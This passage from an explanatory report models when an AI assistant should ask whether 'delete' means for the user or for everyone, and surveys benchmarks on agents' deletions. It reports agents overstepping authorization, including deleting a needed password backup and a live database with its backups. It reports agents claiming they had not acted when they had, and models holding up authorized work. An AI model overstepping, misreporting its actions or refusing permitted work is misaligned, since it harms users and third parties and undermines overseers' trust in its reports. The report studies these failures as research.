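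That range is too wide for us to choose between the local-first default and inference. In the earlier example, the threshold for deleting globally was 87% or 55%, depending on how many missed recalls users caught. The highest guess is above both thresholds, and the other two are above only the lower one.

The true share for unclear requests to an assistant could well be lower than any of these. Users who urgently want a message back may make that clear by saying "unsend" or "before she sees it", so more of the remaining unclear requests would come from people who just want something out of the way. Assistants are also useful for clearing out dozens of old chats, and people doing that are more likely to want local deletion than people deleting a single message. On the other hand, people who have just sent something embarrassing may be too rushed to say more than "Delete that!"

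These studies don't support even a rough guess about what people expect "delete" to do to shared folders, calendar events or photo albums. Nine in ten of the Bochum participants were under 35, and they deleted a message from a conversation between two people, so none of them had to consider a group such as former colleagues.

Developers of AI assistants could learn what users expect "delete" to do by asking whether to delete an object for the user or for everyone, and recording the answers by the object's type and age. They would also need to count how often users delete only their own copy and later ask to delete the others. That count would miss users who never noticed that the other copies remained, so the recorded answers would be the better guide.

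## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

Before asking a question, an assistant has to weigh the likelihood and harm of each possible mistake against the user's trouble in answering. Developers therefore couldn't decide when it should ask just by knowing how often users want an object gone for everyone. A 40% chance that the user wants this may justify a question about a shared folder but not about an old holiday photo, because a wrong guess about the folder does much more harm.

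### Comparing the three choices

As before, *p* is the probability that the user wants global deletion, *M* is the loss from a missed recall and *O* is the loss from overreach. Deleting locally has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and deleting globally has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *O*. An assistant that can't ask should therefore delete globally when *p* is above *O* / (*O* + *M*).

A third choice is to ask the user which scope they meant. If the answer is reliable, asking burdens the user equally whichever scope they wanted. Call this burden *c*, which is mainly the time and attention needed to read and answer the question. If *c* is 1 and *M*, the harm from a missed recall, is 50, then a missed recall is as bad as 50 unnecessary questions.

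The assistant can now compare asking with each deletion. Asking beats local deletion when *c* is less than *p* × *M*, which means that *p* is above *c* / *M*. It beats global deletion when *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × *O*, which means that *p* is below 1 − *c* / *O*. The assistant should therefore ask when

*c* / *M* < *p* < 1 − *c* / *O*

It should delete locally when *p* is below this range and globally when *p* is above it.

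Sometimes no value of *p* satisfies both conditions. A question is most valuable when the two deletions have the same expected loss, which is then *O* × *M* / (*O* + *M*). If asking does more harm than that, the assistant should never ask. For example, if either mistake would do 1.5 units of harm, a reliable answer can prevent at most 0.75 units of expected harm, so a question that does 1 unit of harm isn't worth asking.

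Besides taking up the user's time, too many questions can make an agent less likely to complete its task. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many questions could come up while an agent handled simulated retail and airline tasks. The agent's success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate number, then leveled off or fell. The paper suggests that unneeded exchanges distracted the agent.

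### Three worked cases

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and *c* is 1 throughout.

| | Embarrassing message | Chat photos deleted to free space | Old shared folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of global intent (*p*) | 95% | 5% | 40% |
| Loss from missed recall (*M*) | 50 | 2 | 5 |
| Loss from overreach (*O*) | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Expected loss, local deletion | 47.5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Expected loss, global deletion | 0.5 | 38 | 36 |
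| Expected loss, asking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Asking is best when *p* is between | 2% and 90% | 50% and 97.5% | 20% and 98.3% |
| Best choice | Delete globally | Delete locally | Ask |

For the embarrassing message, a complaint about a coworker, the assistant is so confident the user wants global deletion that even a quick question has a higher expected loss than the occasional mistake. If the assistant were only 85% sure, deleting globally would have an expected loss of 1.5 and asking would be better, provided that the coworker wasn't about to read the message. The Bochum study led to rough guesses of 57%, 68% and 92% for how often senders want global deletion. With the losses in the table, asking is better at the two lower rates and deleting globally is better at the highest.

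Being unsure isn't enough to justify a question. Suppose the assistant thought there was a 50% chance that the user clearing out photos wanted them gone for everyone. Deleting them only for the user would then have an expected loss of 1, the same as asking. Asking would be no better, because leaving a few holiday photos on other people's phones does little harm.

Asking about the folder is most valuable when the assistant is about 92% sure that the owner wants it deleted for everyone. At that point, deleting it only for the owner and deleting it for everyone each have an expected loss of about 4.6. An assistant that asks only when both readings seem about equally likely would miss the cases where asking about the folder helps most.

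Real assistants won't have such exact numbers. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper about AI agents that listen to speech, notes that models often misjudge their own confidence and that losses are usually described only in words such as "hard to undo". This imprecision matters little for the folder, where asking is best at almost any plausible *p*. It matters more for the message, where doubling the loss from overreach would make asking as good as deleting for everyone.

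Spoken requests add more uncertainty. If an assistant is 95% sure that the user was speaking to it, 95% sure who was speaking and 95% sure what they said, it is only about 86% sure of all three. That is below the 90% needed to delete the message for everyone without asking, even before the assistant considers which deletion the user meant.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes a method for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example is LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut used the message a user had open to estimate how likely they were to want a calendar or an appointment. It did nothing if this was unlikely, asked the user if the likelihood was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in what it could if this was very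 likely.

Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants it to. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the program to act, the expected values of acting and not acting are two straight lines. The program should act when the probability is higher than the point where they cross. Adding a third line, for asking, typically replaces that single threshold with two, so that the program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the higher one. The thresholds *c* / *M* and 1 − *c* / *O* come from the same construction, with local deletion in place of doing nothing.

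When LookOut did nothing, the user's calendar stayed the same and the user could still open the program by clicking an icon. Local deletion, however, changes something, and in some apps the user can't reverse it. A deletion assistant therefore has a fourth option, which is to leave the object alone, as it does while waiting for an answer.

Horvitz's thresholds could change with the circumstances. If a user is in a hurry, failing to provide wanted help does more harm, so the program should act at a lower probability. Users could also set the values or the two thresholds themselves. Someone using a deletion assistant could do much the same by telling it, "Always ask about shared folders, but never about a message I've just sent."

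### When waiting for an answer is risky

The user's answer to a question about the complaint may come too late, because the coworker has already read the message or the recall window has closed. Let *h* be the chance of this. A user who wanted the message deleted for everyone then still suffers the loss *M* from a missed recall, so the expected loss from asking is *c* + *p* × *h* × *M*.

When *M* is 50 and there is no chance of a late answer, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 90% sure that the user wants global deletion. A 5% chance of a late answer lowers that threshold to 72%, and a 20% chance lowers it to 45%. At 20%, even the lowest guess from the Bochum study is high enough to favor deleting the message for everyone at once. The folder has been there for two years, so waiting hardly affects its threshold.

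The assistant also needs a plan for when the user is away and doesn't answer. LookOut waited for a time that depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That works for an offer to schedule a meeting, but if an assistant gives up on the complaint in the same way, the message stays in the group, which is no better for the user than a missed recall.

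When the assistant can't wait any longer, it should delete the object for everyone only if its confidence that the user wants this exceeds *O* / (*O* + *M*). This threshold is 17% for the message, so an assistant that is 50% sure should delete it for everyone just before the recall window closes. The threshold is 92% for the folder, so an assistant that is 50% sure should delete it only from the owner's account, or leave it alone if the owner can spare the storage for another day.

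Asking is also less worthwhile if users often ignore the question. Suppose the assistant asks about the folder and deletes it locally if the owner hasn't replied by evening. If half of owners never reply, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 units, the same as from deleting locally at once. Leaving the question open until the owner returns avoids much of this loss.

### When the answer is wrong

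Users sometimes press the wrong button or misunderstand the options. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper about AI agents that adapt to users' preferences, analyzes a simple case in which all mistakes are equally bad and answers are equally likely to be wrong in either direction. If the agent simply follows the answer, asking then costs the price of the question plus the chance of a wrong answer. For deletions, the two mistakes also need different weights. If a fraction *e* of answers are wrong, asking costs

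*c* + *e* × [*p* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *O*]

For the folder, if one answer in 20 is wrong, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 × 38 = 2.9 units, compared with 2 units for deleting locally without asking. Almost all the extra loss comes from owners who wanted to keep their colleagues' copies but chose "For everyone" by mistake. Approval fatigue makes this mistake more likely.

The assistant can reduce this loss by treating the two answers differently. If the owner chooses "Just for me", the chance that they wanted global deletion falls from 40% to about 3%, so the assistant can go ahead. If they choose "For everyone", the chance rises to about 93%, barely above the 92% needed to prefer global deletion. A second question that adds 1 unit of loss is then worthwhile, such as a preview that names the people who would lose the folder.

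About 41% of owners would see the second question. If their answers to it are reliable, the whole procedure has an average loss of about 1.5 units, so asking is again better than immediately deleting only for the user. The embarrassing message doesn't need a second question, because an assistant that was already 95% sure is more than 99% sure once the user answers "For everyone".

### Delete locally, then offer the rest

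The assistant can remove the folder from the owner's account first and then ask, "The other nine people still have it. Should I remove it for them too?" The owner has to reply only if they wanted it deleted for everyone.

If replying to the offer takes as much effort as answering a question, this approach has an expected loss of *p* × *c*, while asking first has a loss of *c*. For the folder, the expected loss is 0.4 units instead of 1. As long as users always read the offer and the assistant can carry out the larger deletion, offering the rest is better than asking first whenever there is any chance that the user wanted only local deletion.

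But the second step can fail if the user doesn't read the offer, the recall window closes, or the app no longer allows global deletion. If it fails with probability *f*, the expected loss becomes *p* × [(1 − *f*) × *c* + *f* × *M*]. For the folder, asking first is better when *f* exceeds 37.5%, assuming the owner eventually answers.

The wording of the offer also affects how often the second step works, because people don't always explain what went wrong. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people each play someone who needed a plan, such as a delivery schedule, and who knew facts that the AI agent lacked. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the replies left out the fact needed to correct it. A standard simulated user left it out only 7% of the time, so tests that use only simulated users may overstate how well corrections work. A user who sees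 that only their own copy is gone may likewise just say, "That's not what I wanted." If the offer names the other nine people, the user can correct the mistake by answering "yes".

For uncertain cases, Horvitz similarly recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly, so that users have less to undo. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and let the user choose. Opening the wrong week did no lasting damage because the user could go to another one.

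Local deletion can do lasting damage in apps such as WhatsApp, where it soon rules out global deletion. The offer is then worthless, and the expected loss goes back to *p* × *M*. Take an ordinary message with *p* at 40% and both mistakes costing 10 units:

| Choice | Expected loss if the app still allows global deletion | Expected loss if local deletion rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Delete locally, then offer the rest | 0.4 | 4 |
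| Ask first | 1 | 1 |
| Delete globally | 6 | 6 |

The best choice therefore depends on the app, even when the user, message and request are the same. If the assistant isn't sure how the app works, it should ask first unless the second step has less than about a 17% chance of failing.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends a well-known result about the value of information. Leaving aside the burden of asking, an assistant that asks before acting can expect to do at least as well as one that doesn't, provided that the same actions remain available after the answer. Asking whether to delete for the user or for everyone meets that condition unless the recall window closes before the user answers. Deleting for the user first doesn't meet it if that rules out deleting for everyone, because the assistant can't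 then do so even if the user asks.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that an irreversible action can remove later options, and that a simple threshold may not be the best rule for a series of decisions. To use *c* / *M* correctly, the assistant has to count the loss of the chance to delete for everyone later as part of the harm in *M*.

### Losses that fall on other people

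The 60 units of harm in the folder example include losses to the former colleagues as well as to the owner. Suppose 5 of those units fall on the owner, who would have to apologize and resend the files, and 55 fall on colleagues who lose their work. An assistant that counted only the owner's losses would delete the folder for everyone without asking once it was more than 80% sure, rather than 98.3% sure. At 85%, it would expect deletion to cause a loss of 0.75 units, but the expected loss to everyone, including the owner, would be 9 units.

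*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the agent-related artifacts it examined. People affected by an agent's action were often not the ones who had given the agent permission, and they rarely received notice or had a way to challenge the action. The assistant therefore shouldn't lower *O* on the assumption that colleagues will catch an overreach and complain in time.

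Counting harm to other people can also favor global deletion. When a user has posted a friend's home address in a group, the harm to the friend is included in *M*, which makes the assistant readier to delete the message for everyone. But any global deletion the user wanted still counts as harmless in the decision model, so the model doesn't cover requests the assistant should refuse, such as one to erase evidence of harassment.

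In Pochampally's tests of ten language models, making an action irreversible reduced how often the models acted by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points. Making the result visible to other people changed the rate by between −16.7 and +1.7 points. This is a reason not to assume that a model will consider the other people who share an object unless a developer tells it to, although visibility isn't the same as harm.

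### How 2026 methods decide when to ask

In 2026, researchers proposed several methods that help a language model decide when to ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule as the decision model. The language model estimates how likely each possible intent is, simulates the possible answers to a question and calculates how much they would improve its choice. It asks the question when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

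Dong and colleagues tested whether the method responded to stakes by giving agents two guessing tasks, one worth 1 point for identifying an animal and the other worth 10 for diagnosing a disease. The penalty per question was the same in both tasks, but the agents asked more questions about the disease. Across all their tasks, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

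It did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In one set of guessing games, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Even an agent with the right rule can ask too many questions if it misjudges the value of an answer.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compare the value of asking with the value of acting, but they include the possibility that the user will correct the assistant afterward, so their method is the closest match to deleting for the user first and then offering to delete for everyone. In one test, an agent prepared meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given a few examples, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about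 a fifth as many questions.

In another test, agents answered ambiguous questions, either with one final answer or with a chance for the user to correct them. Allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections when a small language model used this method, but increased it with every other method tested. The approach works well there because the agent can still give the right answer after a wrong one. An assistant using it for deletions would also need to know when deleting an object for the user prevents deleting it for everyone later.

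In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train a model to ask clarifying questions instead of having it calculate the value of each one. Training rewards a question if the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. It also adds 0.30 to the reward when the model asks about a request labeled ambiguous, and subtracts 0.30 when the model fails to ask about one or asks about a clear request.

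On a set of questions about financial documents, the trained model replied with a clarifying question to 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the correct text, up from 0.581 before this stage of training.

This training gives the same bonus for asking however harmful a mistake would be. If someone labeled "delete these photos" ambiguous, it would penalize an assistant for deleting them locally without asking, even though in the illustrative photo case that deletion has an expected loss of 0.1 and a question has a loss of 1. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) also leaves out the stakes. Its method has a model estimate how incomplete a request is and ask once the estimate reaches a fixed threshold, so requests to delete a holiday photo and a shared folder could get the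 same estimate.

None of these methods has a separate term for harm to third parties. Dong and colleagues score an action by how well it matches what the user wants, minus a penalty for asking questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count what the user gains and loses, including the loss from receiving the wrong result. Li and colleagues reward correct answers and well-timed questions, and Matsnev uses only the uncertainty in the request.

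Developers could include other people's losses in the two methods that calculate a question's value. For the old project folder, they could lower the value of a global deletion for each colleague who still opens the files. They would have to decide how much each colleague's loss should count against the owner's convenience, and asking the owner more questions wouldn't settle that.

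## What current AI agents do with unclear deletion requests

An assistant that followed this decision model would be more cautious about deletions that are hard to undo or that take something away from other people. Tests of current AI models give good evidence that they are more cautious in the first case, but little evidence that they are in the second.

Pochampally's DelegationBench, published in October 2026, includes 48 pairs of scenarios written to differ in a single feature, with 12 pairs for each of four features. In one pair, the user says, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder," and the agent is about to remove a thumbnail image. In one scenario it would move the image to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, and in the other it would delete the image permanently. Ten models judged each scenario five times, and three students each judged it once.

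| What changed within the pair | Change in how often models chose to act (points) | Change in the students' majority view (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The user no longer asked for the action | −78.3 to −100 | −8.3 |
| A mistake would do more harm | 0 to −65.0 | −10.0 |
| The action could not be undone | −16.7 to −63.3 | −10.0 |
| Other people would see the result | −16.7 to +1.7 | 0.0 |

All ten models were more reluctant to act when the action was irreversible. That helps with shared objects only if the model knows which deletion is irreversible. On WhatsApp, "Delete for me" can be undone for only five seconds, while the owner of a shared Google Drive file has 30 days to restore it from the trash. A model that assumes deleting for everyone is always the permanent option will be cautious about the wrong deletion.

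The last row doesn't show that the models made a mistake, because most of the students favored acting in all of its scenarios, whether or not other people would see the result. Seeing a result is also different from losing a copy, since a colleague who sees a new calendar entry loses nothing, but one who loses access to a folder may lose work.

These effect sizes are rough. Each feature's 12 pairs come from only three families of scenarios, and the students were few and technically trained. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about harm and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, the effect of raising the stakes falls from 41.7 to 12.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rises from 65.0 to 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

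The median model also asked permission more often in scenarios about files (42.6%) than in those about communication (25.4%) or calendars (13.8%). Pochampally didn't match the scenarios across these groups, so the difference may come from what happened in them rather than from the kind of object. If the pattern holds more widely, an agent is less likely to ask before acting when an organizer says "Take Thursday's meeting off my calendar" than when an owner wants an old project folder deleted, although both deletions can affect other people.

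### Asking less when acting

In those trials, each model saw a proposed action and said whether it should go ahead. When a user says "Delete that message," the assistant has to put together the command itself and decide, without being prompted, whether to stop.

To test this, Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns to finish. At any turn, a model could ask the user a question instead of using a tool. The table shows how often each of the eight models with complete results asked for permission.

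| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |

The other two models also asked less when acting. The cause isn't clear, because the settings differed in several ways. When acting, a model had to write its own action instead of seeing a proposed one, answered in a different format and read nothing about permission. But a request to delete a message is much more like the acting setting. A developer who shows a model the command for deleting a message from eight people's histories, and asks whether it should run, will probably see more caution than users get.

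How often a model chose to act also depended on how the question was presented. When Pochampally put the same questions in five equivalent ways, the rate varied by between 4.2 points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 points (GPT-OSS-20B). A developer could therefore conclude that a model is careful or careless with deletions because of how the test happened to be worded.

Agreement with people is also an unreliable measure. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a rule that chose a response by looking for certain words and phrases. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. An assistant that asked a question whenever it saw the word "permanently" could often agree with people without considering who would lose what.

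### What stated limits change

Models do much better when they are given the rule. Pochampally tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on cases in which a written policy settled whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged across the cases that called for acting and those that called for asking, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions, which they asked because a case mentioned a review or a legal hold (an order to preserve evidence).

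In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents, which work on software and can run commands on a computer, behave with and without stated limits. They wrote 76 harmless tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a passage setting out what the user had authorized. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never exceeded that authorization when the passage was included, but did so in 17.1% of tasks when it was left out. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the passage raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%.

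In one of the study's tasks, the user casually asks for a folder to be tidied. The folder holds two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some passwords and keys. Qu and colleagues tried four agent products, and three of them removed the junk as asked but also deleted the backup, which the user needed.

The 17.1% figure comes from a small, hand-picked set of tasks. The researchers also tested a larger set of 500, in which they varied the style of the request, the number of distracting files and other features. Stating the limits still helped the same agent and model on these tasks, but the effect shrank to 2.6 points.

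The choice of agent product made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Qu and colleagues ran the agents with permission checks off, so a Claude Code user who leaves them on could catch some of these actions. The risk to a shared folder could therefore differ greatly between apps that run the same model.

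These results are encouraging because a model that follows written policies almost perfectly should also be able to follow a standing instruction such as "When I say delete, remove only my copy unless I say otherwise." But Pochampally's cases included the necessary facts. An assistant handling a real request has to find out who organized the meeting, or whether the chat is a Telegram supergroup, before it can tell what the rule requires. Neither experiment included a rule about whose copies to delete.

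### When the request leaves something out

Ji and colleagues tested requests with missing details on a larger scale. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task involved in running software systems, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on a program's code). They worded each task in 32 ways, making 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether the system was contained or shared, so that a mistake would spread to other people.

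Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and agent program on the tasks with confirmation prompts off. An automatic check compared the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than the task needed. Agents did one or the other in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives this range but omits the fact that it excludes runs in which the agent did nothing. The range is 27.0% to 46.3% when all runs are counted.

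Vague targets caused most of the errors. When the wording named one specific object, agents that acted took only the correct action 67.9% of the time. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and they changed a wrong object in 75.1% of cases. If several messages could be the one meant by "delete that message", an assistant has to work out which one to delete before it considers whose copies to delete.

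Agents acted about as often when warned that a system was shared or live (64.0% of runs) as when the wording placed the task on a contained system (65.5%). This experiment comes closer to the situation of other holders than Pochampally's visibility test does, because a mistake would affect people who hadn't made the request. However, the warning mentioned both shared use and irreversibility, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

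Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that sees three branches matching "the old one" can easily tell what to ask, while a warning that others depend on the system signals danger without pointing to a missing fact. Results from DelegationBench fit this explanation. In 12 of its scenarios, a necessary fact was plainly missing, such as which of two files with the same name to move, and all ten models asked for it in all 600 trials.

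If that is right, an assistant is more likely to ask about scope when its tool lists the choices. If the tool has two options named "for me" and "for everyone", the assistant can see that the user hasn't picked one. With a command that has no scope setting, such as Microsoft's command for calendars, nothing shows the assistant that a choice is missing.

The program an AI model runs in also affects whether it asks the user or just stops. One OpenAI model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% in another program, OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it. If a user wants an embarrassing message deleted from a group and the assistant stops without asking, the message stays there and the user doesn't know that anything is wrong.

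Some tasks were risky even when the agent found the right target. In the two groups of tasks that required working through a shared mechanism, such as the one that directs a website's traffic, the agent did more than necessary in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs. In the groups that required changing a single self-contained object, the rate was at most 37.6%. The Dropbox user who wanted to clear one folder from their own account faced a similar risk, because a subfolder that looks separate can belong to a structure other people use.

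### When the action itself is ambiguous

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on eight kinds of situation in which they should hold back. One kind is ambiguous actions. For example, "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving old emails, deleting them or unsubscribing from newsletters. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks, each with one clear task and one that contains a reason to stop. To pass, an agent has to carry out the clear task and either decline the other or ask about it, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

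Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing an average of 59.5% of pairs across the eight situations. It passed only 33.3% of the pairs on ambiguous actions, where scores ranged from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 53.3% for GLM-5. The models could do the tasks but often didn't notice that the user hadn't said which action to take. Most failures were on the unclear task in each pair, where average accuracy was 37 points lower than on the clear one.

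Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, with only 30 to 39 pairs for each situation, so a single pair can change a score by about three points. This is too little data to show which model handles ambiguity best, but enough to show that none of the 17 handled it reliably.

This result is the closest of these to the choice between local and global deletion, because a request to delete a shared message also has more than one plausible meaning. But the scoring fails any agent that carries out the key action on an ambiguous task, whichever version of the action it picks and however well it explains itself. An assistant that deleted a message only for the user and then offered to delete it for the other seven would fail too, though a defender of the local-first default would call that the right response. A low score therefore can't show that an agent handles shared objects badly unless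 one already accepts that it should ask first.

Models in the benchmark were also no more careful when a task involved an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They held back correctly on 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of information-only tasks.

In 2.6% of the tasks where they should have stopped, agents took the action and then said they hadn't. For GPT-5.1, the figure was about 10% among tasks that would change something. This failure would undo the main safeguard of the local-first default, the assistant's accurate report of whose copies remain, because a user who reads "I haven't deleted it for anyone else" has no reason to check.

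### Going beyond what the user authorized

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The example of Emily, whose agent deleted promotional emails when she had asked only for suggestions, is invented. They turned the real cases into 286 tasks and gave them to four models in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Every task could be completed without overstepping, but the agents did something the user hadn't authorized in 19.2% of runs.

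Agents overstepped, taking an action they weren't authorized to take, in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the combination of model, settings and program. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference overall (19.1%, compared with 19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would directly harm someone and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't rely on an assistant to leave other people's copies alone based on its sense of how much they would mind.

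Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, because Zhang and colleagues didn't assign some agents to ask and others not to. Runs in which an agent asked may have differed in other ways, such as how obvious the limits of the task were. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the program, the amount of reasoning and the subject of the task.

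Asking could also plausibly have caused the difference. The user in these tests was another AI model instructed to refuse any unauthorized action an agent proposed, so an agent that described such an action could learn that it was not allowed. The simulated user was always available and had fixed preferences, whereas real users may be slow to reply or still undecided.

Agents consulted the user in only 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Whether users get a chance to say whose copies they meant could therefore depend heavily on which assistant they use.

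### Holding back authorized work

Agents can also be too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), by Oguz Serdar and Cuneyt Mertayak, tests workplace decisions in which the agent already has all the information it needs. It counts both unsafe actions and unnecessary requests for human approval as errors. According to Pochampally, it finds that models wrongly hold up authorized work far more often than they wrongly allow unsafe work.

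*DelegationBench* found that models held back in 19.4% to 29.0% of the scenarios where the students' majority view was that they should act, and acted in 20.2% to 58.8% of those where it was that they should hold back. Most models had a higher rate of wrongly acting than of wrongly holding back, the reverse of the pattern in *SteerBench-Work*. The two benchmarks use different scenarios and different standards for what counts as authorized, so neither set of results is a general measure of how cautious AI models are.

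Too much caution can cause harm when objects are shared. When a user says "Unsend that message for everyone" a minute after posting an insult, asking whether they are sure only delays the deletion, and deleting only the user's copy may leave them unable to withdraw the message.

*SteerBench-Work* bases its finding on models judging actions shown to them, but models ask less when they act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite held back unnecessarily more than any other model when judging, but asked for permission in only 4.2% of tasks when acting. A developer who saw only the first result and trained the model to hold back less might end up with an assistant that almost never asks before deleting anything.

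### Accidents outside the laboratory

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that AI models use to act on a person's computer and accounts, deleted a large number of emails from its user's inbox. Deleting an email ordinarily leaves other people's copies alone, so this deletion was only for the user. Such deletions can still do harm, because an assistant can remove far too much from one person's account.

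In a case from September 2026, deleting linked folders also deleted the real files. A linked folder looks like an ordinary one but only points to a folder stored elsewhere. Removing the link should leave the original in place, but software that follows the link can delete what is inside. Leaving a shared folder differs from deleting it in a similar way, because the command determines whether only the user's entry disappears or the stored folder does too.

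Ji and colleagues describe an accident that did affect other people. In 2026, an agent working for a company called PocketOS was handling a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. This disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the system and had no part in the instruction. That case differs from the group chat because the agent deleted the wrong object, and nobody had asked it to delete the live database. In the group chat, the assistant has been asked to delete a message and has the right one, but it is unclear whether to delete it only for the user or for everyone.

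### Testing "for me or for everyone"

None of these benchmarks or accidents shows how an agent chooses between deleting something only for the user and deleting it for everyone when the user hasn't said which they want, though several come close. *ClawsBench* (2026), which places agents in simulated workplaces, includes the rule "Scope deletions narrowly". Under this rule, an agent cleaning up emails should delete only those that clearly match the user's criteria and keep anything ambiguous. The rule covers only which emails to delete, so an agent could pick the right message and still remove it from everyone's history.

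Some simulated apps don't let an agent choose between deleting a message for one user and deleting it for everyone. *EnvScaler* (2026), which generates software for agents to work in, has a messaging tool whose delete command removes a message from the whole system, while archiving a conversation hides it for one user. An agent that practiced there could learn that deleting a message always means deleting it for everyone, which would be wrong in WhatsApp or Signal, where "delete" can mean either.

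Existing scoring methods would also need to change. Most of these studies look for agents that do too much, so an agent that does too little can pass as careful. Two reviewers who checked a sample of agents' actions for Pochampally found six that were narrower or safer than the proposed action, and judged all six safer. That judgment is reasonable for a file cleanup, but not when the user wants to withdraw a password from a group chat.

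A direct test could use the paired design of DelegationBench and AgentAbstain. The agent would get a group chat, a tool that can delete for the user or for everyone, and the request "Delete that message." In one version, the user would have posted an insult a minute earlier, and in the other, they would be clearing out a chat from last year. Testers would check every member's history, including the user's, to catch both failures to delete for everyone when needed and deletions that went too far. They would also compare the agent's report with what it had deleted.

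Researchers should repeat the test in an app where deleting an object for the user makes it impossible to delete it for everyone later. An agent that deletes for the user and then offers to delete for everyone may do well in the original app but badly in this one, where it can't carry out the offer. Giving the agent a deletion tool with no scope setting would show whether it notices the omission or simply accepts the default.

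Results for older models may not hold for newer ones. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) set pairs of agents against each other on shared systems and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered with the other agent's work in 100 episodes, whereas earlier models did about nine times in ten. Those agents had a written record of who was responsible for what. A user who says "Delete that message" supplies no such record, so even a model that reliably respects stated boundaries still has to infer the boundary.
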